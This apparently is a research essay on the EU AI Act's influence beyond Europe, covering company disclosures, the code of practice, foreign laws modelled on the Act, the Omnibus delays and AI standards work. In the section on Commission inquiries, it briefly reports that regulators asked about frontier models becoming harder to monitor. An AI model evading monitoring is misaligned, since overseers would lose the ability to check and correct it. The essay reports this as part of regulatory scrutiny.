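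Brookings distinguished between hiring platforms and hiring tools made for one client. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on a single worldwide network of users, so the company would struggle to apply European rules to only part of it. A firm that builds a separate model for each employer could follow the Act for its European clients and ignore it for the rest.

Most predictions about whether companies outside Europe will follow the AI Act cannot be tested yet. The strongest ones are about high-risk systems, whose rules start in December 2027 at the earliest. General-purpose models are the best available test, because their developers already have duties under the Act.

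### About 96 companies

The most cited evidence for a worldwide effect is *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO of what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors publish about their use of AI. It found that 13% say they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework, and that 53% of those name the AI Act. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that, in the Foundation's further analysis of the same data, 47% of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU.

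About 96 of the 2,972 companies in the study, or roughly 3%, are based outside the EU and cite the Act. The 47% figure is much higher because it is a share of only about 205 companies. Those 205 are 53% of a group of about 386, which is 13% of all the companies in the study.

The first two percentages match the original report, but the news account changes what one of them means. Hajdari writes that only 13% of companies have any formal AI governance framework. The report's 13% are companies that say they align their strategy with one, and it also found that 40% have a board or committee overseeing AI. Many companies evidently govern AI in some way without naming an outside framework. (Hajdari also gives the total as 2,973, which makes no difference.)

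The result still reflects well on the Act's standing, because more than half of the companies that name a framework name the Act, even though its main duties have not yet taken effect. American companies are the largest national group outside the EU, at 35%, or about 34 companies, although the United States has no general AI law. About 18 of those are in information technology, and one in five of the American IT companies in the data cites the Act. This roughly fits the forecasts, since these companies are likely to sell software in Europe. The Foundation describes the effect as visible but "not yet broad-based".

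Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the location of their headquarters doesn't establish this. Microsoft is based outside the EU and has to obey the Act for what it sells there, and the article explains that the law reaches organisations abroad. Finding imitation among the 96 companies would require removing every company with European customers for its AI, then checking whether the others had changed anything. The number left might be very small.

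A company can also cite the Act without doing much to follow it. Only 12.4% of all the companies studied report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, which is one of the Act's central requirements for high-risk uses. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on some basics, such as having a clear AI plan and board oversight. This is probably because large companies with big legal departments are better at both governing AI and mentioning foreign laws, rather than because the Act improves governance abroad. EU companies do better on staff training, with 49.4% offering retraining or AI literacy programmes, compared with 40.6% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act.

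Counting citations can also miss influence. A company might copy the Act's risk categories into its internal rules and never mention where they came from.

### The Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the clearest sign of foreign companies' intentions is a document they can sign. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that turns the Act's short legal duties into specific steps, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it has three chapters:

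- **Transparency**, with a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright**, with ways to meet the duty to have a copyright policy.
- **Safety and Security**, with practices for managing the most severe risks. It concerns only the few developers with the most advanced models.

Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reported that xAI criticised the rest of the code as "overreach".

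Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. Yet Meta had already published a safety framework under the non-binding Seoul commitments, so it seems to have objected to the EU's terms more than to writing such a document.

No Chinese developer is on the list either, although Zhipu accepted the Seoul commitments. Siegmann and Anderljung thought European rules were less likely to change how Chinese companies behave, because most of the dominant ones did little business outside China and the others already had separate products for foreign markets. The first reason is weaker now that anyone can download models such as DeepSeek's.

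Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the legal duties behind it. A company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which the Commission says will reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta has to meet the same obligations another way, as does xAI for transparency and copyright.

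According to Hajdari, the Thomson Reuters Foundation says Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI voluntarily aligned with parts of the code to keep their access to the European market. But a company that does something to keep its right to sell in Europe is complying, even if it chose the method. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is too strong, since Meta refused and did not have to leave Europe, but it is closer to how the incentives work than "voluntarily" is.

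### Questions from Brussels

These incentives grew stronger on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power to restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. He says it now expected developers to have their documents ready, and either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

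By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's questions put mild pressure on companies, and its capacity to go further is in doubt. Bradford lists skilled regulators with the power to punish as one of the conditions for the Brussels effect. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They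 wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in its tests. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Did developers' safety documents change?

Under the code, developers of the most advanced models should write a Safety and Security Framework. It must explain who inside the company is responsible for managing severe risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. Companies must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

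Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning suggests that duties like these should spread beyond Europe, because a company that trains one model for the world can hardly appoint someone to manage the risk of a cyberattack only in Europe.

It is much harder to show that the code changed what companies do. Most of the big developers had safety frameworks before the code appeared, and California's law requiring them followed two months later. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. Such an explanation could describe new practices adopted because of the code or existing ones relabelled to fit it.

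Dated versions of each developer's framework would help show whether the code changed its practices worldwide or only in Europe. If a developer added the code's four roles after July 2025 and applied them to all its work, the EU could fairly claim to have changed how the company is managed worldwide. If the roles appeared only in a document for the Commission, the company would have made a separate version for Europe, though one that took little effort. There is little public evidence either way so far, so the worldwide effect on frontier developers remains a reasonable inference from how they build models.

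The Commission's questions might lead to changes that are easier to trace. If OpenAI tightened control of its agents after an inquiry from Brussels, it would probably do so for all of them. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly predicted that a company that finds a fault while complying in Europe may feel obliged to fix it elsewhere, because an American court could later ask why it had not. They added that the same legal risk might lead some companies to keep their European products separate, so that a fault found in Europe would not count as a warning about products sold elsewhere.

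### Faint traces in privacy policies

Privacy policies are useful evidence because companies publish them and web archives keep the old versions. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of the policies of 11 developers from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel, up to August 2025. It identifies 3,463 sentence-level changes and compares their dates with product launches and regulatory events.

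Tao and colleagues found that product launches and regulators' actions were the main reasons for changes, though companies often responded to regulators with a delay. The study offers only weak evidence of the AI Act's influence. Its clearest case of enforcement against a developer came under the older data protection law, when Italy fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for telling users too little about how it processed their data.

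This is partly because the study ends in the month when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Privacy policies are also unlikely to reflect those duties, which concern technical documents, copyright and safety testing. A similar study of developers' safety frameworks would be a fairer test.

Still, counting mentions of a law in company policies is an unreliable way to measure its influence. Some companies replaced the names of particular laws with broader phrases, so a law may have shaped a policy that no longer mentions it. Developers also copied and adapted one another's clauses, so a sentence that appears in several policies may not have come from a regulator. OpenAI also has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which is to be expected because a second version costs little to write.

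### Products that Europe gets late, altered or not at all

Some American technology firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times. Separate European products like these are evidence against the Brussels effect.

Some companies have also kept AI products out of Europe for a time. Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year because of the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle both images and text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, who had questioned its plan to train AI on Europeans' posts.

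These cases show that a large market doesn't guarantee that companies will offer Europeans every product, let alone adopt European rules elsewhere. But they arose mainly from competition and privacy law. Clear cases of a company withholding or altering a product because of the AI Act are harder to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence in the Act's favour, because the rules most likely to make a product unprofitable have not yet taken effect. Companies also have reason to blame regulation for delays that have other causes. And some products are missing from Europe for reasons that have little to do with EU regulation, as when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations in September 2026.

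A delayed European launch can still spread the Act's rules abroad if the company uses the time to improve the product to meet the Act, then sells the improved version everywhere. If the company instead switches off a feature only for Europeans, the Act has changed only the European product. If it leaves Europe altogether, its departure shows that the law has force, but its customers elsewhere gain none of the law's protections.

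Hiring software should provide a better test from December 2027. If LinkedIn then changes its candidate recommendations in every country, while firms that build tools for single employers comply only for their European clients, the reasoning behind both 2022 forecasts will have held up well. Brookings also raised the possibility that a vendor could sell the same software everywhere but charge its European customers more, which would be easy to miss by comparing only the products.

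## Do other governments copy the AI Act?

Other governments have borrowed the AI Act's vocabulary and sometimes its risk tiers, but rarely its penalties or its checks before sale. South Korea's law, which people most often call a copy, bans nothing and caps fines at about €21,000. Brazil's bill follows the European model much more closely, but it was apparently still before the lower house in mid-2026. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, the part other countries imitate most.

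### Laws that people call copies

| Country | What resembles the AI Act | What differs | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for "high-impact" AI; labels on AI-made content | No bans or compulsory audits; very low fines | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Risk tiers; conformity assessment; separate duties for providers and deployers | Some bans protect public order | In force since March 2026, with more time for existing systems |
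| Brazil | Banned and high-risk tiers; impact assessments; fines tied to turnover | More rights for individuals; payment for copyright holders | Senate passed it in December 2024; lower house apparently still considering it in mid-2026 |
| Peru | Banned and high-risk uses | Weak oversight | Law of 2023, with detailed rules since September 2025 |
| Canada | "High-impact" tier; fines tied to worldwide revenue | Left the contents of the tier to later regulations | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
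| Japan | Very little | No tiers, bans or fines | In force since 2025 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act is the world's second law of its kind, according to Edaily, a South Korean newspaper. It puts extra duties on AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, most of which are also on the EU's high-risk list. But according to CEPA, developers only have to file a risk review with the science ministry. Outside certification is optional, and officials mostly step in once a system is on sale. In the EU, a company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million alone is about 700 times South Korea's maximum fine.

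South Korea seems to have taken its AI law's high-impact tier partly from Europe and its computing threshold from the United States. The law's safety duties for the most powerful models start at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold and the same figure as in Biden's revoked executive order and California's law. South Korean legislators also began proposing AI bills in 2020, the year before the European Commission published its draft of the AI Act.

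South Korea's government is putting guidance before punishment in the first year of its AI Basic Act. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls the law a reference case for other countries (Shim, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*), though it has an obvious interest in light enforcement. Companies have still struggled to tell which systems count as high-impact. In November a lawyer complained that the law doesn't make clear who owes which duties and gives too little help to people harmed when an AI system acts by itself (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*). Ten days earlier, the national AI strategy committee had decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (Kim, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

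Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025, is closer to the AI Act in form. It sorts systems by risk, separates the duties of providers from those of deployers, and requires conformity assessments for high-risk systems. Vietnam probably did not arrive at that combination independently. It also chose binding rules although ASEAN, of which it is a member, had published a voluntary guide. Like the EU, Vietnam prohibits using AI to exploit vulnerable groups, but it also prohibits fake content that seriously threatens national security or public order. Kazakhstan's law, in force since January 2026, also combines risk tiers with bans on manipulation and social scoring. Taiwan's law, which took effect the same month, mostly sets out principles and leaves the risk categories to the digital ministry.

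Brazil's bill would give individuals more rights than the AI Act does. A person affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. The maximum fine is lower than the AI Act's, at 50 million reais or 2% of turnover in Brazil. CEPA notes that pressure from industry has already weakened some of the high-risk provisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) described Brazil as "legislating ahead of several G7 members".

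Canada's AI bill would have fined the worst offenders up to 5% of worldwide revenue. It lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament suspended in January 2025, and the next government showed little interest in reviving it. CEPA counts two AI laws in Peru that echo the EU's approach, plus seventeen bills, but analysts doubt that Peru has the oversight to make them work.

Japan did not copy the AI Act, even though its privacy rules were close enough to Europe's to win formal EU recognition in 2019. Japan's AI law only asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice. Japan put more effort into the G7 code of conduct, which it had launched.

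Norway is the most complete case of adoption, since it is writing the AI Act into its own law. But under an arrangement from the 1990s, Norway gets access to the EU's single market in return for adopting the market's rules. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how attractive the AI Act is to governments that are free to refuse it.

### What the broader surveys found

CEPA concluded in 2025 that the AI Act was inspiring few imitators. Besides Peru, it found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, and Canada's bill had already lapsed. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since joined the still-short list. CEPA offers several explanations. The law combines product audits, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It makes start-ups pay for compliance before they have sold anything. The EU also moved before the G7, the OECD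 and the Council of Europe had finished their own work. And governments that agreed on the need to protect privacy are less sure that AI will do more harm than good.

Schwab and colleagues did a narrower, more detailed study of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. They read the original laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded each provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where they could confirm that a jurisdiction had no rule, they recorded that too. Local experts helped check the results, which are current as of 30 July 2026.

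Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding documents did not define general-purpose AI. Definitions appeared mostly in guidance and strategies, where they matter least. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so regulators usually have to wait for misuse before they can act. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required developers to evaluate their models.

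Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, so its appearance elsewhere is reasonable evidence of European influence. The counts suggest that this influence is mostly on wording. However, the percentages are shares of provisions rather than countries, so a country that publishes a lot of guidance lowers the binding share even if it also has a strict law. Brazil and Vietnam borrowed rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which the study leaves out unless they bear on general-purpose AI.

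*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) studies how ready companies in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt are for the Act. It takes business situations, such as a credit-scoring company serving a European bank, and compares how local law would help the company in Johannesburg, Lagos, Nairobi or Cairo. It found that existing rules on data protection, finance and cybersecurity help, but do not settle which risk category a system belongs to or whether a company counts as its provider. Copying the Act would have settled both, which suggests, though only indirectly, that none of the four countries has done so.

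### The Brussels side-effect

In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) asked whether the AI Act's spread would be good for the values the Act is meant to protect. They expected the Act to become a limited global standard, mainly for high-risk systems and powerful general-purpose models, and thought this could leave people's rights less well protected.

The argument starts with the EU's limited powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights does not by itself give it that authority. It does have broad authority to harmonise rules for the single market, so the Commission wrote the AI Act as a market law and modelled it on product-safety rules, under which a manufacturer checks a product against technical requirements before selling it.

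In product safety, risk means the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. This works for a faulty brake, but many rights violations are hard to measure this way. Suppose a city installs a thousand cameras that recognise faces. Each camera may be accurate and secure, yet together they could discourage people from attending protests. Assessing each camera as a product could easily miss that harm, because the harm builds up from many small intrusions.

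Because the AI Act lets companies and private standards bodies work out how to meet its requirements, engineers decide much of what a right means in practice. Almada and Radu fear that the public will assume a certified system respects people's rights, and that developers will neglect anything the certification checklist omits.

Other governments could avoid this problem, because most do not have the EU's constitutional limits and can write laws that protect rights directly. But countries with few AI specialists may copy the European text anyway, including a compromise they did not need to make. Almada and Radu thought this was less likely than the same effect through companies.

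The record since then only partly supports them. Brazil's Senate adopted the Act's risk tiers and added rights that individuals can use, as a government free of the EU's limits should. South Korea kept the language of risk but dropped most of the product-safety procedure, so faithful copying can't explain its weak protection. Vietnam fits the warning better, since it shows that the Act's categories work equally well in a one-party state with its own view of which content is dangerous.

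The final AI Act also does more for rights than a pure product law would. Some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people will be able to demand an explanation of certain decisions. A government that copied only the risk tiers and the paperwork would leave out these protections.

### Influence by treaty

A treaty can spread rules without relying on the market or imitation. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, began work on AI in 2019 and published a draft convention in December 2023. The draft set principles such as equality, privacy and human dignity for all AI systems within its scope, without first sorting them into tiers. Almada and Radu thought it could make up for what the AI Act lacks.

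The EU saw a risk of conflict between the AI Act and the proposed convention. In November 2022 its member states authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. Under the draft instructions, the Commission was to seek a risk-based convention that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave an important role to technical standards and certification. Almada and Radu distinguish this from the Brussels effect because the EU was bargaining directly with other governments. They also consider it self-defeating because the EU was trying to make a rights treaty more like a product-safety law.

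The EU secured a Council of Europe AI convention that is compatible with the AI Act but does not copy it. The convention has no list of high-risk uses, and it asks governments to consider whether to ban any uses of AI. EU members apply EU rules among themselves. The United States and several allies did not want the treaty to bind private companies automatically, so a compromise lets each government choose how to deal with them. The EU, Britain and the Biden administration were among the first to sign in September 2024.

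The convention's reach is uneven too. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe negotiated it, five of them Latin American, but none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

Some governments may adopt the convention instead of copying the AI Act. According to CEPA, Switzerland has decided against its own version of the Act and plans to implement the convention through small changes to existing laws. It can therefore show a commitment to rights without requiring conformity assessments. The more governments choose this route, the more the EU's values will spread without its procedures, which is the reverse of what Almada and Radu feared.

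### Do exported rules burden poorer countries?

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects the main complaints about European rules in poorer countries. Critics argue that the rules assume a different society and economy, and regulators with more money and staff. They also object that most of these countries had no part in writing the rules.

The African Union's AI strategy of July 2024 shares some language with the AI Act but groups risks by the kind of harm they could do to African societies. These risks include electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, unemployment, unequal access to AI, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Regulators using the AI Act's tiers would miss most of them, since a data centre can deplete a town's water supply even if it runs only low-risk software.

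One reply is that nobody has forced African governments to adopt the EU's risk tiers, and on the whole they have not. The Nigerian bill that Okolo and Raji examined requires risk assessments but has no risk categories. The Kenyan bill would set up a professional society and a licensing system. Schwab and colleagues later found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. Some of the demand for strict rules evidently comes from within these countries.

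This reply doesn't help companies, because the Act can affect them whatever their own government does. Okoro and Radeljić point out that a European customer may write the AI Act's requirements into its contracts, so a supplier in Nairobi has to provide evidence about its data, testing and human oversight to keep the business. A small supplier may be unable to get that evidence from the firm that built its model. Okoro and Radeljić recommend that the EU publish guidance for organisations outside Europe and that European customers ask for no more than the risk justifies. Copying the AI Act might help such a supplier if local regulators taught companies how to comply, but it would also put the same work on other local firms that never sell to Europe.

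### What the EU postponed

Accounts of the AI Act's timetable conflict, partly because the EU postponed some rules days before others became enforceable. It did so through an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026).

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
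| Marking of AI-made content by generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A regulatory sandbox, where firms can test AI under supervision, in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

By August the EU had delayed parts of the AI Act and begun enforcing others, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Even specialists mix up the dates. In October, Okoro and Radeljić still told African companies that important rules for high-risk systems had applied since August, although the Digital Omnibus had delayed them. European Parliament Research dates the adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May, but the regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June and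 the member states' decision on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

The Commission's original proposal caused more confusion. Under it, the start dates for the high-risk rules would have depended on when technical standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed.

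Some effects of the delay will be permanent. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's main requirements to machinery law, which the Commission must update to match. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

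Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. Raposo had wanted the EU to ease the demands on high-risk systems, but those demands are largely intact.

### Did Washington force the delay?

The Trump administration had put pressure on the EU. In the spring of 2025, after Vance's speech in Paris, American diplomats objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been discussing changes to the AI Act with his administration.

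Europeans were also asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesperson said there would be no pause. The bodies writing the standards had already missed a deadline in April, then missed an extended one in August. On 18 November France and Germany backed a one-year delay to the high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed the Omnibus the next day. Lutnick's offer to link tariff relief to digital rules came five days later, so it can't have prompted the proposal, though it may have influenced the negotiations that followed.

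The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is better evidence than the order of events. The rules on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American AI developers, went ahead on schedule. The delayed rules affect European banks, employers and manufacturers as well as American software companies. If Washington had dictated the changes, it would surely have asked first for relief from the code and the Commission's new powers. The European Parliament reports that it approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, which suggests wide support within the EU.

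American pressure probably made a delay easier to agree on, but the missing standards and the European lobbying could have caused one without it. The US government might still have influenced how firmly the Commission uses the powers it kept. That would be much harder to detect, because regulators rarely explain why they decide not to open a case.

### Does the retreat weaken the example?

The postponement can't explain why so few governments had copied the AI Act by 2025, because Canada's bill had lapsed and Japan had passed its law before the Commission proposed any delay. The postponement could matter a good deal for bills still under discussion. A Brazilian company that opposes the high-risk rules can now point out that Europe was not ready for them, and Trump's tariff threat gives governments another reason to hesitate.

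The EU's later start also leaves other legislatures without European results to study. South Korea's rules on high-impact AI will have been in force for almost two years when the EU's equivalent begins, and Vietnam's law also took effect well before it. A government that wants to know whether such rules catch unfair hiring software or only add paperwork will have to study South Korea's experience before the EU's. If South Korea's light approach seems to work, it may become the more popular model.

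Schwab and colleagues describe a more general doubt from the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that Europe could once regulate foreign technology because few politicians elsewhere paid attention. He argues that AI is now too important to Washington for this to continue, and thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries can still close gaps in their own laws, for example by giving their evaluation bodies the power to act on what they find.

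While the AI Act was still a proposal, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* warned that by racing to regulate, the EU "may find itself alone at the finish line". Among the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, the EU remains the only one that requires developers to evaluate their general-purpose models.

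## Do safety leaders get to write the technical standards?

Safety leaders have written some of the technical standards for AI, but experienced standards staff seem to have helped them more than a reputation for safety. Britain turned its AI security code into a European standard with few changes, by a route it had already used for smart devices. The EU has one officially cited standard under the AI Act, more than three years after it asked for a set of them. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, but in September 2025 it held none of the 19 leadership posts in the main international committee on AI.

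### From proposal to publication

That committee is SC 42, which ISO and IEC run jointly. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for Britain and ANSI for the United States. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 49 participating countries, 26 observers and more than 800 experts. A typical standard takes five steps:

1. A national body proposes a project. The participating countries vote on it, and at least five must promise to supply experts.
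2. A working group writes a draft. A convenor runs the group, and a project editor looks after the text.
3. Committee members comment on the draft, and the group responds to each comment.
4. National bodies vote over three months. Under the rules of ISO, two-thirds of the participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard. A text that fails the vote goes back for more drafting and another attempt to resolve the comments, as Britain's AI Standards Hub explains.

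If all 49 participating countries voted and no one else did, 13 votes against would block a standard. No country can pass or block a standard alone, so countries have most of their influence before the vote, as Büthe and Mattli found in other industries. A state that supplies the first draft gains most. The editor decides how to word what the group has agreed. The chair and secretariat control the agenda and timetable, but ISO's rules require a chair to set aside their own country's position.

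ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, shows how long the process takes. It covers how an organisation manages its use and development of AI. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 and approved the project a year later (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard came out in December 2023, only a month after the Bletchley summit, so the summit can hardly have influenced the text.

Three other bodies matter here:

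- JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, Europe's counterparts to ISO and IEC. It writes the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act.
- ETSI, based in France, began as Europe's telecoms standards body. Companies join it directly, including companies from outside Europe.
- NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department. It publishes technical guidance but does not put it to a vote of other countries.

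NIST shows that a government can shape practice without going through a formal committee. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing AI risks. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that American agencies and procurement officials increasingly expect companies to follow it. Colorado's first AI law let companies cite the framework in their defence, although the state replaced that law in 2026. The framework also remained in place after the revocation of Biden's executive order, which had promoted it.

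### How European law becomes an engineering requirement

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a documented way of controlling how they design, test and maintain their products. Article 17 lists what this must include but leaves the details open. EN 18286, the first European standard written for the Act, supplies those details. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

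Suppose the maker of a hiring tool discovers that the tool unlawfully rejects older applicants. The Act requires the maker to report the incident, and to do this reliably, it must already have decided who investigates, who contacts the authorities and where the records go. An auditor can check these arrangements much more easily than a general promise to act responsibly.

After a European standard is published, the Commission checks whether the text accurately reflects the law and then cites it in the EU's official journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The standard gains its presumption of compliance only after that citation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited on 14 October.

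The Commission amended its May 2023 request for standards in January 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that the measures also removed stages from the process, which several committee members thought could undermine consensus.

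JTC 21 met in Copenhagen the following month. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, an account of the meeting by Europe's trade unions, the Commission stressed that it urgently needed the "long-overdue" standards. On the second day of the meeting, the Commission proposed postponing the rules that the standards were meant to support.

EN 18286 covers only quality management. Companies also need standards on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The Commission cited the first standard three months after its adoption. If the others appear at the end of 2026 and citation takes as long, companies will have about eight months to apply them before the rules on listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027.

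### How much of it comes from ISO?

Europe bases some of its AI standards on international ones. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO and CEN can develop a text together and hold parallel votes, and IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement. JTC 21 has adopted several ISO texts as European standards, including those on AI terminology and risk management. SC 42's 2025 plan provides for a joint vote with JTC 21 on a series about AI in safety functions, such as a system that stops a machine when someone comes too close.

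American and Chinese experts take part in SC 42, so they have some influence on Europe's standards when Europe adopts an ISO text. But Europeans also had a large part in those texts. In October 2020, the editors of both the terminology and the risk management standards came from Germany.

JTC 21 has had to write much of its own material for the AI Act's main requirements. ISO standards usually treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. A bank whose credit model loses little money and attracts no lawsuits may be managing its own risk well, even if the model unfairly refuses thousands of borrowers. An ISO risk standard could help the bank organise its work but would not require the result the Act demands.

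The two committees have struggled to coordinate their work. The ISO/IEC *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists the use of the Vienna Agreement and its IEC equivalent among the challenges carried over from 2023, and it was still listed a year later. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) says European and international bodies could adopt each other's standards, so that some compliance requirements would be the same in the EU, the United States and China. The more Europe tailors its standards to its own law, the less other countries will want to use them unchanged.

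Foreign companies also have a hand in writing the EU's own standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies, some of them American. Questions to the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts were followed by a complaint, which the European Ombudsman has dealt with. A company with engineers to spare can send them to drafting meetings for years, which few charities or small firms can do.

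### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

While Europe's standards were late, companies could already use ISO/IEC 42001. Accredited auditors certify organisations against it, usually for three years with yearly checks. Dhiman calls the standard the de facto way for an organisation to certify that it governs AI well.

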